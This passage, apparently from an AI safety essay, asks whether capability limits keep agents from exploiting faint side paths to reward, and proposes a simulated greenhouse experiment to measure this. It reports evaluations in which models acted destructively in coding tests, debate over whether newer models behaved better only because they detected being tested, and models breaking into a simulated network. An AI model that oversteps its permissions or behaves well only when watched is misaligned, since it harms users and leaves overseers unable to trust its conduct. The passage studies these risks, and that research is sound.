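Capability alone doesn't seem to determine how often models overstep, because newer models didn't do it more in comparisons from 2026. Both Anthropic and the UK institute found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model. In coding tests where the testers supplied the start of the model's output, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

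Developers change the training as well as the capability from one model to the next, so these figures cannot separate their effects. They are still evidence that training can more than offset any increase due to greater capability, at least in situations that testers think to set up. Ability has risen quickly. In December 2026 the UK institute reported that two new OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network, which an earlier one had never done. The models had been assigned to break in, so the result is little evidence of what they would do unasked.

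In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. The best guess in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact it but removed nothing.

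Safety of that kind may disappear as the agent improves, just as the cost that keeps the greenhouse agent away from its operators may, and it may do so without warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, as Pan and colleagues saw in their small networks.

### A direct test

None of these cases varies the strength of a path and the power of the search together, though that would not be hard to do in a small simulated world.

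Suppose a simulated greenhouse has 99 settings, such as watering times, each worth about one point if the agent gets it right. Random plans get about half of them right, so they score about 50 points with a standard deviation of about 5. Pulling a lever in the building next door takes nothing away from the plants and adds 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 points, depending on the version of the world. A sixth version, in which the lever does nothing, serves as the control, because an agent that breaks ties at random may pull a useless lever half the time.

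A leak counts as used if agents pull the lever in at least 60% of runs, compared with 50% in the control. A hundred runs per condition would separate these rates by about two standard errors. The outcome measure is the faintest leak that agents use at each level of search.

For some simple kinds of search, we can calculate the result in advance:

- **Blind sampling.** The agent keeps the best of n random plans. With a leak of 1 point, the chosen plan pulls the lever about 57% of the time after 10 draws, 65% after 1,000 and 73% after a million. With a leak of 0.1 points, a million draws raise the figure only to about 52%, and reaching 60% would take more than 10^20 draws.
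- **Trial and error.** Chance events now add a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points to each season's score. The agent tests the lever by pulling it in half of its trial seasons, then does whatever gave the higher average. A leak ten times fainter takes a hundred times as many seasons to detect.
- **Planning with a correct model.** The agent knows the rules of the world and works out the score with and without the lever. It uses every leak, however faint, after two calculations.

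| Search method | Faintest leak used after 10 tries | After 1,000 tries | After 1 million tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind sampling | 10 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| Trial and error on the lever | 1 point | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| Planning with a correct model | 0.001 points | 0.001 points | 0.001 points |

A faint path provides a very wide margin in the top row, a moderate one in the middle row and none in the bottom row. The middle row is closest to evolved hardware, where noise limits what selection can detect. Thompson remarked that each trial must be accurate enough that noise does not hide the small improvements evolution depends on, and did not know whether shorter trials would have worked.

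Some agents are penalized λ points per nat for diverging from a base distribution. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward of such an agent into what people really want and a spurious feature, which affects the agent's choices only through its weight divided by λ. The faintest leak that such an agent uses in the simulated greenhouse should therefore be proportional to λ, at about 0.4 × λ by the 60% standard.

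Trained neural networks are the interesting subjects, because nobody can work out the answer for them beforehand. Experimenters could train networks of several sizes in the same way and on the same reward, which would avoid the problem with comparing commercial models. If larger networks moved from the pattern in the middle row towards the one in the bottom row, faint paths would offer little lasting protection. If the strength of the faintest leak that the networks used levelled off as they grew, that would support treating path strength as a safety margin.

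Two variations would test other parts of the argument. In the first, pulling the lever would lower the crop's score by 0.05 points, and the planner should stop using the two weakest leaks but keep using the other three. In the second, the lever would work only after the agent had entered a password that random plans almost never contain. The leak would then be rare instead of weak, and trial and error would almost never discover it.

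A simulation contains only the leaks that its programmers put there. Bird and Layzell similarly argue that a simulated search cannot find a truly new sensor, because the experimenter has already decided which outside influences exist. The same test is possible with real electronics. Experimenters could repeat the oscillator runs in a room shielded from outside radio waves, varying the number of generations and the power of a single transmitter between runs. They would then switch off the transmitter and see which circuits failed. For each number of generations, the lowest power at which circuits still came to depend on the transmitter would be the faintest leak that the search had used.
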